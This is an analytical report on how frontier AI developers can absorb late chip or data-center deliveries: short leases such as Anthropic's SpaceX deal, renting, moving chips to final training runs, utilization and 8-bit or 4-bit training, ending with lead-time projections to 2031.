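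A ten-year contract is an expensive way to cover a six-month delay, unless the developer will still need the chips afterward. A developer growing its compute 4× a year probably will. The larger problem is that other companies' long contracts tie up chips, so a developer with a sudden need can't rent them even if it could pay more.

The SpaceX lease gives both companies more flexibility. Either can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short term. SpaceX also told US regulators that it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models.

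Ninety days' notice may be enough time to move inference users elsewhere, and it is about as long as Grok 3's entire training run. But a developer that started an eight-month run at such a site and received notice in the first week would lose the chips after little more than a third of the run. It could save the model and continue somewhere else only if it had found another large cluster by then.

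Anthropic may leave SpaceX first. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, but he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. TMTPost (钛媒体) wrote that SpaceX was offering the cluster from early 2027 for about $5 per GPU-hour. It is a rare public example of a large connected cluster available to rent. Renting it for 100 days would cost about $600 million. At 40% utilization, it would deliver 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, a third of Grok 4's training compute. A developer using 300,000 H100e for a training run could gain a little over one month of slack by adding the cluster, if all the sites could work on the same run.

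### When the landlord is late too

A tenant also depends on its landlord's construction schedule. Two of the sites with reported delays, in Shackelford County and Denton, were meant for tenants of Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting helps with a site delay only if the landlord's site is already operating or is closer to completion than the developer's own.

In Anthropic's filing, about $214 billion of roughly $895 billion in commitments of all kinds are for arrangements that one side can end or that depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can get financing, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity could arrive late, shrink or never come if its suppliers can't borrow enough, so even a developer with plenty of money can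 end up without chips.

Cape Fear Advisors points out that only about $4 billion of the $214 billion is due before October 2027. The SpaceX lease could end in spring 2027. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new sites open. If those sites are late, it will have to keep renting at short-term prices, and SpaceX could use the same 90 days' notice to ask for a higher price.

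Several companies that rent computing capacity to AI developers also compete with them. In its filing, Anthropic listed the risk that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first. It has begun to lease dedicated data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Anthropic can reserve the buildings early and choose chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Leasing this way makes Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but the buildings can still be late.

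### One developer's gain is another's loss

Renting moves chips between companies without adding to the world's supply. When SpaceX handed over Colossus 1, it gave up about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. It could do this because Colossus 2 was growing quickly.

Suppose two developers each have a million H100e, and one rents 300,000 from the other. The tenant's capacity grows by 30%, equal to 2.0 months of trend growth, while the landlord's shrinks by 30%, equal to 2.7 months. If all new hardware were six months late, the two would still have two million H100e in total, however they divided it.

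Renting can increase total training if the chips' owner was using them badly, as SpaceX may have been at Colossus 1. Frontier developers as a group can also rent chips that now serve other purposes. An industry-wide delay would then affect smaller AI companies and other cloud customers more, because the largest developers would outbid them for chips.

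## How much more training can developers get from chips they already have?

A developer that can't rent more chips can use more of its existing ones for final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research and development (R&D) compute budget on the final training runs of the models it released. Spending a fifth would have doubled the compute for those runs, enough to absorb a delay of 5.2 months. Developers can also get more from each chip by using more of its computing capacity or by calculating with numbers that have fewer bits.

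### Where the compute goes

R&D compute covers final training runs, experiments, unreleased models, and generating synthetic data (training material written by other models). Most of the rest goes to inference for users. Few developers publish the split, so the table combines company filings with press reports that Epoch AI draws on, including for its other datasets.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
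|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures for 2024 are less certain because they come from investor documents that journalists saw that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

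For 2025, the table subtracts OpenAI's projected R&D compute from the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing. The result fits the roughly even split that Epoch AI reported. OpenAI's accounts, as TechSpot reported them, suggest a slightly larger R&D share. About $10.6 billion of its R&D spending went to Microsoft, and its cost of revenue, probably mostly inference, was $7.5 billion. If the $10.6 billion all paid for compute, R&D's share was 59%.

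Anthropic's R&D share may have grown since. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. But the 2025 figures are based on leaked projections, so part of the apparent change could come from differences in accounting.

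### The final run's share

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs, including post-training, took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

For the two Chinese companies, they took R&D compute spending from the listing documents and matched it to models released about a quarter later, because developers pay for a model's training before it comes out. They then converted each model's training compute into money:

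**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Utilization and price are both guesses. The cost of pre-training was calculated 50,000 times, using random values of 15–35% for utilization and $1.50–3.00 an hour for price. The cost of the same run varies almost fivefold between the extremes of those ranges.

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's figure for the final runs' share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending leaves out servers it owns and so understates the total.

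OpenAI's figure depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges by a mid-range price gives about $390 million, out of roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs.

All three shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If final runs reach 40% utilization and everything else reaches 20%, a tenth of the spending buys 18% of the FLOP. Giving the final run ten times the chip time would still give it ten times the compute, because chips moved from experiments should also reach the final run's higher utilization.

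### What a larger share is worth

The table starts from a final run that takes 10% of R&D compute. The last column shows how much the developer has to cut from experiments, synthetic data and other research.

| Final run's share | Training compute | Slack | Cut in other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5× | 3.0 months | 6% |
| 20% | 2× | 5.2 | 11% |
| 30% | 3× | 8.2 | 22% |
| 50% | 5× | 12.0 | 44% |
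| 100% | 10× | 17.2 | 100% |

The first doubling of the final run seems to require diverting relatively few chips. A developer could also take these chips from serving users. If R&D gets half of the fleet and the final run uses a tenth of that half, doubling the run takes a tenth of the chips that serve users. A developer that starts from MiniMax's 22.6% share has much less room. It can expand the run by at most a factor of 4.4, which is enough for 11 months of growth.

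But the 10% is a share of a whole year's compute, and a final run doesn't last a year. OpenAI's fleet nearly quadrupled during 2024 and had perhaps 200,000 H100e when GPT-4.5 was in training that summer, so the run used between a fifth and half of the chips OpenAI had at the time. If R&D had about 150,000 H100e and GPT-4.5 used about 63,000 of those, giving the run every R&D chip for the same number of days would have multiplied its compute by only 2.4, equivalent to 6.5 months of growth. Getting the rest of the factor of ten would require a run that lasts all year. Longer runs are a separate way to increase training compute, so including that gain here as well would count the same chip time twice.

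Ordinary growth may also use up this margin, even when hardware arrives on time. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if their fleets grew more slowly. It estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2× a year. At those rates, a final training run that started at 10% of the company's compute would need 23% after one year and 52% after two.

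### What the other chips are doing

Developers run experiments to find out what to train. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run, according to Transformer. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example of what happens when a company commits without being sure. It trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn thinks xAI tried to "brute force their way to a result".

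Suppose that algorithms improve 3× a year and that progress slows in proportion to the cut in other R&D. Raising the final training run's share of compute from 10% to 20% for a year would then leave algorithms about 12% less efficient than otherwise. That loss is small compared with the gain from doubling one model's compute, but later models inherit it too, and after about six of them the losses add up to as much as the one-time gain. The assumption of proportional slowing is crude. Researchers would presumably cancel their least promising experiments first, so a small cut should slow progress less than this assumption implies, and a deep cut should slow it more.

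Moving research chips to a model's final training run is made a little easier by the timing of research. Most experiments for a model come before its final run, and once the design is fixed, developers use the research chips to work on its successor. They can then reassign those chips without harming the current model. Synthetic data generation is harder to cut, because the final run may need the data for training.

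Serving users brings in money for new chips. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, Forlini reports. That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, but most of that compute went to R&D. If less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers, each dollar spent serving them came with more than five dollars of revenue. Moving a billion dollars' worth of chips from users to training could therefore cost several billion in sales. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller than this average implies, because a developer would first limit free users and heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions.

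Taking chips from users also means giving up more revenue than before. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). A developer also may not be able to move all of its inference chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that developers may not control those chips well enough to use them for research. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

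Google and Meta could in principle also move chips to training from advertising, recommendations or cloud rentals, though those businesses help pay for chips. Epoch AI isn't sure that their frontier labs use even half of the parent companies' compute.

Some research clusters are probably also too small for a frontier run, because an experiment can run on a few thousand chips or fewer. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips have enough capacity in total. But if only slow links connect them, the developer would have to split the run among 20 groups, far more than the eight in Google's DiLoCo experiments, and the penalty grows with the number of groups. The developer would do better to use these clusters for synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

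A developer willing to disrupt its other work can probably double the compute for its final training run, and perhaps triple it for a few months. Increasing it tenfold would require halting research for the next model, and the run would still have to last a year.

### Have developers moved chips this way?

In 2025, inference took a growing share of OpenAI's compute, and GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's even though R&D spending grew. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, compute was scarcer for experiments than for the final run.

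Anthropic was short of chips in 2026, yet R&D still took most of its compute in the first half of the year. It seems to have protected research and training even though this somewhat hurt its users, and then rented Colossus 1 to make up for it. Its published spending figures don't separate final training runs from experiments, so it could have protected either one.

Plenty of other evidence suggests that chips for serving users were scarce. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue faster, 3DTested reported, though she was also trying to reassure investors about OpenAI's spending. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. OpenAI also shelved its video app Sora as the cost of running its models rose, according to Particle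 News. This is the closest case to a developer giving up a product for lack of compute, but the reported motive was cost, and OpenAI could have used the freed chips for anything.

In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed. This is evidence that the chip shortage didn't affect every AI company, though it doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had spare servers.

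Better inference software and hardware could free chips without hurting users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of compute did almost 1.8 times as much work. If demand had stayed constant, developers could have moved over 40% of their inference chips to training. But demand grew a lot, including among the developers' own staff. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, so an R&D budget can now grow quickly without leaving any more for the final training run.

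The slack in the table is an estimate of what developers could do, not of what they have done. No leading developer appears to have said that it took chips from users or experiments to make up for late hardware. Some may have done so, since a reassignment inside a company leaves few traces.

### Higher utilization

Even perfect utilization would let developers do only two or three times as much training with the chips in a typical large run, and real gains are much smaller. The next table shows the unused capacity implied by some measurements from large runs and simulations.

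| Improvement | Gain in compute | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing slow chips that had cut a ByteDance run from 40% to 30% utilization | 33% | 2.1 months |
| Meta's automatic search for a better way to divide a 100,000-GPU run (simulated) | 1–8% | 0.1–0.6 |
| Raising the useful share of running time from Gemini 2.5's 93% to Gemini 1.0's 97% | 4% | 0.3 |

The gain in the ByteDance row came from a repair, so a developer whose run is already healthy can't count on it. The gains in the other two rows would offset a few weeks of delay at most. Past growth in average utilization offset less than one month of delay a year, and the compute trend already includes it.

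Reinforcement learning leaves more room for improvement. The model spends much of its time generating text, which makes poor use of the chips' arithmetic circuits. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, a discrepancy that suggests how little outsiders know about the real figure. If half of a run's chip time goes to reinforcement learning and engineers double its utilization, the whole run needs a quarter less time. The developer could use that time for a third more training, equivalent to 2.1 months of growth in training compute.

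Engineers have to find these improvements, and they need chips to test them. A hardware delay doesn't speed up that work, except perhaps by making it more urgent.

### Shorter numbers

Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can at best double its training compute on the same chips. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to send.

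Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed but speeds up only part of a training run. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, with 8 spent on arithmetic that can use 8-bit numbers and 2 on communication and calculations that need higher precision. Halving the 8 seconds shortens the step to 6 seconds, a gain of 1.67×, or 3.8 months of growth in training compute. Utilization falls because the chips' actual speed rises less than their peak speed.

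Compute statistics count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, though the 8-bit one is less exact. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values and a 4-bit number only 16, so small corrections to the parameters can round to zero. Developers reduce the damage by giving each block of numbers its own scale and by keeping the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits. The extra FLOP are nearly as useful as the old ones if this works, but otherwise the developer reports a larger run without getting a better model.

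The curves fitted to Charles and colleagues' DiLoCo experiments give a rough estimate that undoing a 1% rise in loss takes about 23% more compute. The table applies this estimate to a format that makes the whole run twice as fast.

| Rise in loss from shorter numbers | Useful gain | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.9× | 4.8 months |
| 1% | 1.6× | 3.6 |
| 1.5% | 1.5× | 2.8 |
| 3.3% | none | 0 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits seems to be near the top of this table. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits in 2024, and reported that loss in smaller test runs stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training. Going to 4 bits raises loss more. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit numbers. Its loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit run for most of training and a little over 1.5% above it at the end, although the two models scored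 almost the same on a broad knowledge test. The 2.8 months for 4-bit training is only a rough guide, because a frontier run is far larger and the exchange rate comes from other models.

A developer can make each switch only once, and some have already switched to 8-bit numbers. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in Denain and Wu's sample whose developer said it had trained with them, but the leading American companies rarely disclose their formats. Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and H100s don't, so a developer still waiting for its first Blackwells can't use the 4-bit option to cover the delay.

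## How do these options combine, and when do they run out?

Few of these options can cover more than about eight months of delay on their own, so a developer facing a long delay has to combine several. Which options still work depends on what is late. The last column of the table applies when a delay hits every developer at once.

| Margin | Chips late, power ready | Site late, chips in hand | Chips and site late | Every developer late |
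|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the run early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older chips | Yes, while someone still makes them | No, they need power too | No | Only as many as factories can still make |
| Linking several sites | Yes, if other sites have chips to spare | Yes, and new chips can go wherever there is power | Yes, if other sites have chips to spare | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Renting | Yes | Yes, at sites already running | Yes, at sites already running | Mostly from companies outside frontier AI |
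| Moving chips from other work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter numbers | Yes, unless only the late chips support them | Yes | Yes, unless only the late chips support them | Yes, on the same conditions |

Amazon seems to have had plenty of chips in 2026 but too few sites with power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, obtained by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and $3 billion a month after that. Some of its US sites lacked the power to run them, so Amazon put racks in warehouses. At about $40,000 per GPU, the price implied by Epoch AI's 23-site design, the August deliveries would be about 125,000 GPUs, or roughly 300,000 H100e, as much as Colossus 1. It is unclear from the emails how many of those GPUs had to wait for power. Microsoft had the same problem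 earlier. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*.

### Chips that arrive nine months late

Suppose a developer's new chips are nine months late but their power is ready. Its training compute falls behind the trend by a factor of 5^(9/12), or 3.3×. The developer has 600,000 H100e, and a fifth of them, 120,000, work on the final run. It then does three things, with gains that are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic:

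- It fills the empty site with older chips, which enlarges its fleet 1.5×, to 900,000 H100e.
- It rents more, which enlarges the fleet another 1.4×, to 1.26 million.
- It takes chips from experiments and users, which raises the final run's share of the fleet from 20% to 32%, or 1.6×.

The final run now has 403,000 H100e, 3.36 times as many as before. That increase equals 9.0 months of trend growth, just enough to cover the delay.

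The final run stays on schedule because the developer's other work gets less compute than planned. If the plan was for the whole fleet to grow 3.3×, the developer would have had 1.6 million H100e for experiments and users. It has about 860,000, a little over half.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Late chips | Older chips | Renting | Moved chips | Combined gain | Slack | Delay left |
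|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.6× | 3.36× | 9.0 months | none |
| No capacity to rent | 1.5× | none | 1.6× | 2.40× | 6.5 | 2.5 months |
| Older chips no longer in production | none | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.24× | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Each gain half as large | 1.25× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.95× | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Uncertainty about how fast training compute grows matters less. The full 3.36× covers 10.5 months of growth at 4× a year and 8.1 months at 6× a year.

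### Why the gains don't always multiply

In the example, the gain from using a larger share of chips for the final run multiplies with the gain from enlarging the fleet, because the developer applies the new share to the enlarged fleet. Older and rented chips both add to the fleet, so their gains multiply only if the 1.4× from renting is measured against a fleet that already includes the older chips. If the developer can rent only 240,000 chips, 40% of its original 600,000, the fleet reaches 1.14 million and the combined gain drops to 3.04×, or 8.3 months.

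The slack is even shorter if all three percentages refer to the 120,000 chips first used for the run. The developer then adds 50%, 40% and 60% of that number and ends up with 300,000 chips, which is 2.5× the original number and gives 6.8 months of slack. The estimate therefore ranges from 6.8 to 9.0 months, depending on what the percentages refer to.

Renting chips and moving chips to training can also be the same gain counted twice. If a developer rents 200,000 chips to serve users and then moves 200,000 of its own from serving users to training, it adds 200,000 chips to the training run, not 400,000.

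Rented chips that join the training run directly need a good connection to the developer's other sites. If the connection slows the whole run by 15%, a 1.4× gain falls to 1.19×, and the slack it provides falls from 2.5 months to 1.3. If the run slows by more than 29%, the developer is better off without the rented site. Renting chips for inference instead avoids this problem.

Older chips compete for power with any new chips that do arrive. Suppose a third of the Blackwells for a new site come on time. They use a third of its power, which leaves two thirds for H100s. H100s do about 57% as much training per megawatt, the midpoint of the earlier estimates, so the site reaches

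**1/3 + 2/3 × 57% = 71%**

of its planned compute. Adding the Blackwells' 33% to the 57% that a site full of H100s would provide gives 90%, which is wrong because it uses the same power twice.

### The same delay at the site

If the site is nine months late instead, the developer has no power for older chips and loses that 1.5×. Renting and moving chips together provide 2.24×, or 6.0 months of growth, so the developer is still three months behind.

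But the developer now has new chips in a warehouse, and it can put them in its existing sites. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that BloombergNEF, a research firm, suggests removing older chips from working data centers to make room for Nvidia's latest. With the same power, Blackwells do 1.6 to 1.9 times as much training as H100s. If H100s provide 40% of the fleet's compute and the developer replaces all of them with Blackwells, the fleet's compute grows by a factor of about 1.3.

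| Late site | Combined gain | Slack | Delay left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting and moving chips | 2.24× | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| The same, if slow links cost the run 15% | 1.90× | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Renting, moving chips and replacing H100s | 2.91× | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Renting, moving chips and training for six months instead of four | 3.36× | 9.0 | none |

Bryant objects that buying even more new chips would add to cloud companies' already huge spending. That objection is strong for a company that would have to order the chips, but much weaker for one that has already paid for racks it can't plug in. Refitting existing halls is probably a bigger problem than the spending, because halls built for H100s often can't cool racks that draw 120 kilowatts, and the developer loses the use of its H100s while it rebuilds the halls.

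The longer run in the last row closes the gap only if the developer starts it two months early.

### When every developer is late

In late November 2026, the bank Nomura cut its forecast of Nvidia's Rubin chip supply for the year by 19%, to 1.63 million (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, 2026). 杨 attributes the cut to the change of chip generation and to shortages of memory and other parts, which may delay some racks until early 2027 (*受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, 2026).

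The missing chips, about 390,000, would fill 5,400 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But Nomura lowered its forecast for all such racks, including those with Blackwells, by only 2,000, to 60,000. Nomura may expect Nvidia to sell more Blackwell racks in the meantime, so older chips would again fill part of the gap. The chip and rack forecasts may also differ because chips ship before racks do.

An industry-wide delay weakens renting more than the other options. The five best-equipped developers used between 38% and 51% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. For all five to expand 1.4× by renting, everyone else would have to give up between a quarter and two fifths of their capacity. If renting and older chips each provide only 1.2× in such a delay, and moved chips still provide 1.6×, the combined gain is 2.3×, which covers 6.2 of the nine months.

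Tenants can't rely on their contracts to replace compute that arrives late. Bryant writes that the London startup Nscale has agreed to provide Anthropic with $44.6 billion worth of compute, and that Anthropic may be able to end the contract without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Ending it would save Anthropic money but leave it looking for chips at the same time as everyone else.

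Data centers may already be running late across the industry. In the same column, analysts at Morgan Stanley expect US developers to have about a third less power through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. If the shortfall were spread evenly, the new chips would provide 1.5× less compute than planned, a loss equal to 3.0 months of trend growth. The effect on the largest training runs should be smaller, since companies will presumably plug in their best chips first and prioritize their most important work.

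Falling behind the trend is also less serious for a developer if its rivals all fall behind too. The trend follows the largest models in the industry, so it slows if every developer slows down.

### A second delay

Suppose the first developer has just made up for its nine-month delay when the next generation of chips slips by six months. The total delay is now fifteen months, which leaves a gap of 7.5×. The developer still has only its 3.36×, so it is short by a factor of 2.2.

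The developer is already using its older chips and rented ones, so it can't draw on them again to cover the second delay. If it only moved chips from other work, the final training run's share of the fleet would have to rise from 32% to 72%, leaving little for users or for the research behind its next model. Even giving the run the whole fleet would cover only 8.5 more months.

Late hardware can restore these margins only if deliveries catch up with the original schedule. If the late chips arrive together with those planned for the following nine months, the fleet returns to its planned size, and the developer can let its rentals end and return the borrowed chips to research. If the whole schedule has slipped by nine months, each delivery brings the fleet only to the size planned for nine months earlier. The gap then stays at 3.3×, and the developer has to keep every margin in use to avoid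 falling further behind.

Nomura seems to expect the first outcome for Rubin. After cutting its 2026 forecast by 2,000 racks, it raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, although it attributes much of the increase to new demand from SpaceX and smaller cloud companies.

Some options can be used only once, such as switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If a developer lengthens its training runs from four months to eight, the next run must also last eight months to keep the gain.

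Regular delays lower the growth rate. If every 12 months of planned progress take 15 months, training compute grows 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Nine months of slack would cover three such delays. Each delay after that would put training compute another three months behind schedule.

### Will hardware take longer as it gets bigger?

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that something like this will happen to the whole industry. Nobody will invest a trillion dollars in AI hardware at once, it reasoned, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will instead pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last because larger expansions require slower kinds of construction. These are its estimates of lead time, the time from planning a project to using the result:

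| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | less than $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

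Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

It may seem odd that less than two tenfold increases cause a five-year delay. The reason is that the extra time builds up over successive rounds. In a simplified version of the argument, each round multiplies compute by 2.2 and at first takes a year. Since 2.2× is 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, *n* rounds take about

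**n + 0.34 × n²/2 years**

Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes 5.3 rounds, and the formula gives 10.2 years for them, close to Epoch AI's date.

Epoch AI expected a slowdown but discussed several ways it could be wrong. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it earns money. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, or pay heavily to build faster, as xAI did with Colossus. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds "4 months instead of 8 months", although its main estimate elsewhere is a year. In the simplified calculation, four months would bring the trillion-dollar fleet forward to about seven years after 2025, and eight months to between eight and nine years after.

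Grid connections could make lead times even longer. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build but 5 to 10 years to connect to the grid. This is one reason developers of the largest sites install their own gas turbines.

However, long lead times don't slow growth by themselves. A company that orders a larger site every year will open a larger site every year, even if each one takes three years to build. Growth slows only if the company waits for results before it orders again, so the argument depends on investors being cautious.

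Investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Epoch's later study of Anthropic's expansion found nearly $50 billion of debt funding plans that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders provided much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom or Google backed most of the debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion for chips without any such guarantee, at 8.5% interest.

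The same expansion avoids some of the longest lead times by using five sites of 168 to 430 MW, which different developers are building in parallel. This works because lead time depends on the size of each site rather than the whole fleet. The drawback is that a large training run may have to span several sites.

### Growth since the forecast

OpenAI's compute budget has grown faster than the 2.2× a year in the forecast. The company committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The simplified calculation would have predicted growth of about 2.0× in the first year. Higher rental prices explain part of the difference because each dollar buys less compute, but they have not risen nearly enough to explain all of it.

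One year is also a short period to judge from. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which suggests a mild slowdown. If the number is 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, compared with 3× a year before.

Growth in world supply has slowed more clearly. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 but has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

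Epoch AI estimates that giving training a larger share of a developer's fleet could sustain 5× growth for one or two more years. That estimate also depends on how fast the fleet grows, because the share can rise more slowly when the fleet grows faster. The next table assumes that the final run starts at 10% of the fleet.

| Growth of the fleet per year | Rise in the final run's share per year | Years until it reaches 50% |
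|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (forecast in 2025) | 2.3× | 2.0 |
| 2.6× (world capacity in 2026) | 1.9× | 2.5 |
| 3× | 1.7× | 3.2 |
| 4× (OpenAI in 2024 and 2025) | 1.25× | 7.2 |

A developer whose fleet grows 4× a year can keep its training compute on trend for a long time. Once its fleet grows only as fast as the world's supply, at 2.6× a year, it could stay on trend for only two or three years, even without delays.

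Money could also become scarcer later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that these companies' spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth then depends on lenders or outside investors, and a few late projects can discourage them more easily.

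### Projections to 2030 and 2031

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic about physical limits. It concludes that training compute can probably keep growing at current rates until 2030 despite shortages of power and chips, as long as investment continues. The lead-time argument disputes that condition. The growth the report expects is also slower than the compute trend, with training compute reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030, or less than 4× growth a year.

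In an independent projection, model scale grows quickly until 2028 and much more slowly afterward. The projection counts only pre-training and assumes three-month runs, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. The last column shows growth of 5× a year from the same starting point.

| Year | Power for the run | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
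| 2028 | 3 GW | 240 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 1,400 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10³⁰ |

In the projection, growth in training compute drops from 3.9× a year before 2028 to 2.2× a year afterward. By 2031 the largest run would use 18 times less compute than the trend implies, putting it almost 22 months behind. These figures assume that every run lasts three months. Extending the 2031 run to the best length of 8.6 months would still leave it 14 months behind the trend.

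The projected models also outgrow the supply of text and other data. In 2031, a developer with about 200 trillion tokens of unique data would have to train on all of it nearly four times. A further delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack, which James reported as delayed to 2028, would limit the size of the 2028 model more than its training compute. The model can train on Blackwells, but it is too large to serve quickly on Nvidia's current type of rack and would need Kyber.

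*Slowdown After 2028* gives a growth rate of about 3.55× a year for the peak hardware speed of the largest training systems, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. Epoch AI's trend, excluding the effect of longer training runs, is almost the same at 3.6× a year. Training compute can grow faster than this only while developers still have room to use other options, such as longer runs.

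### Signs that slack is shrinking

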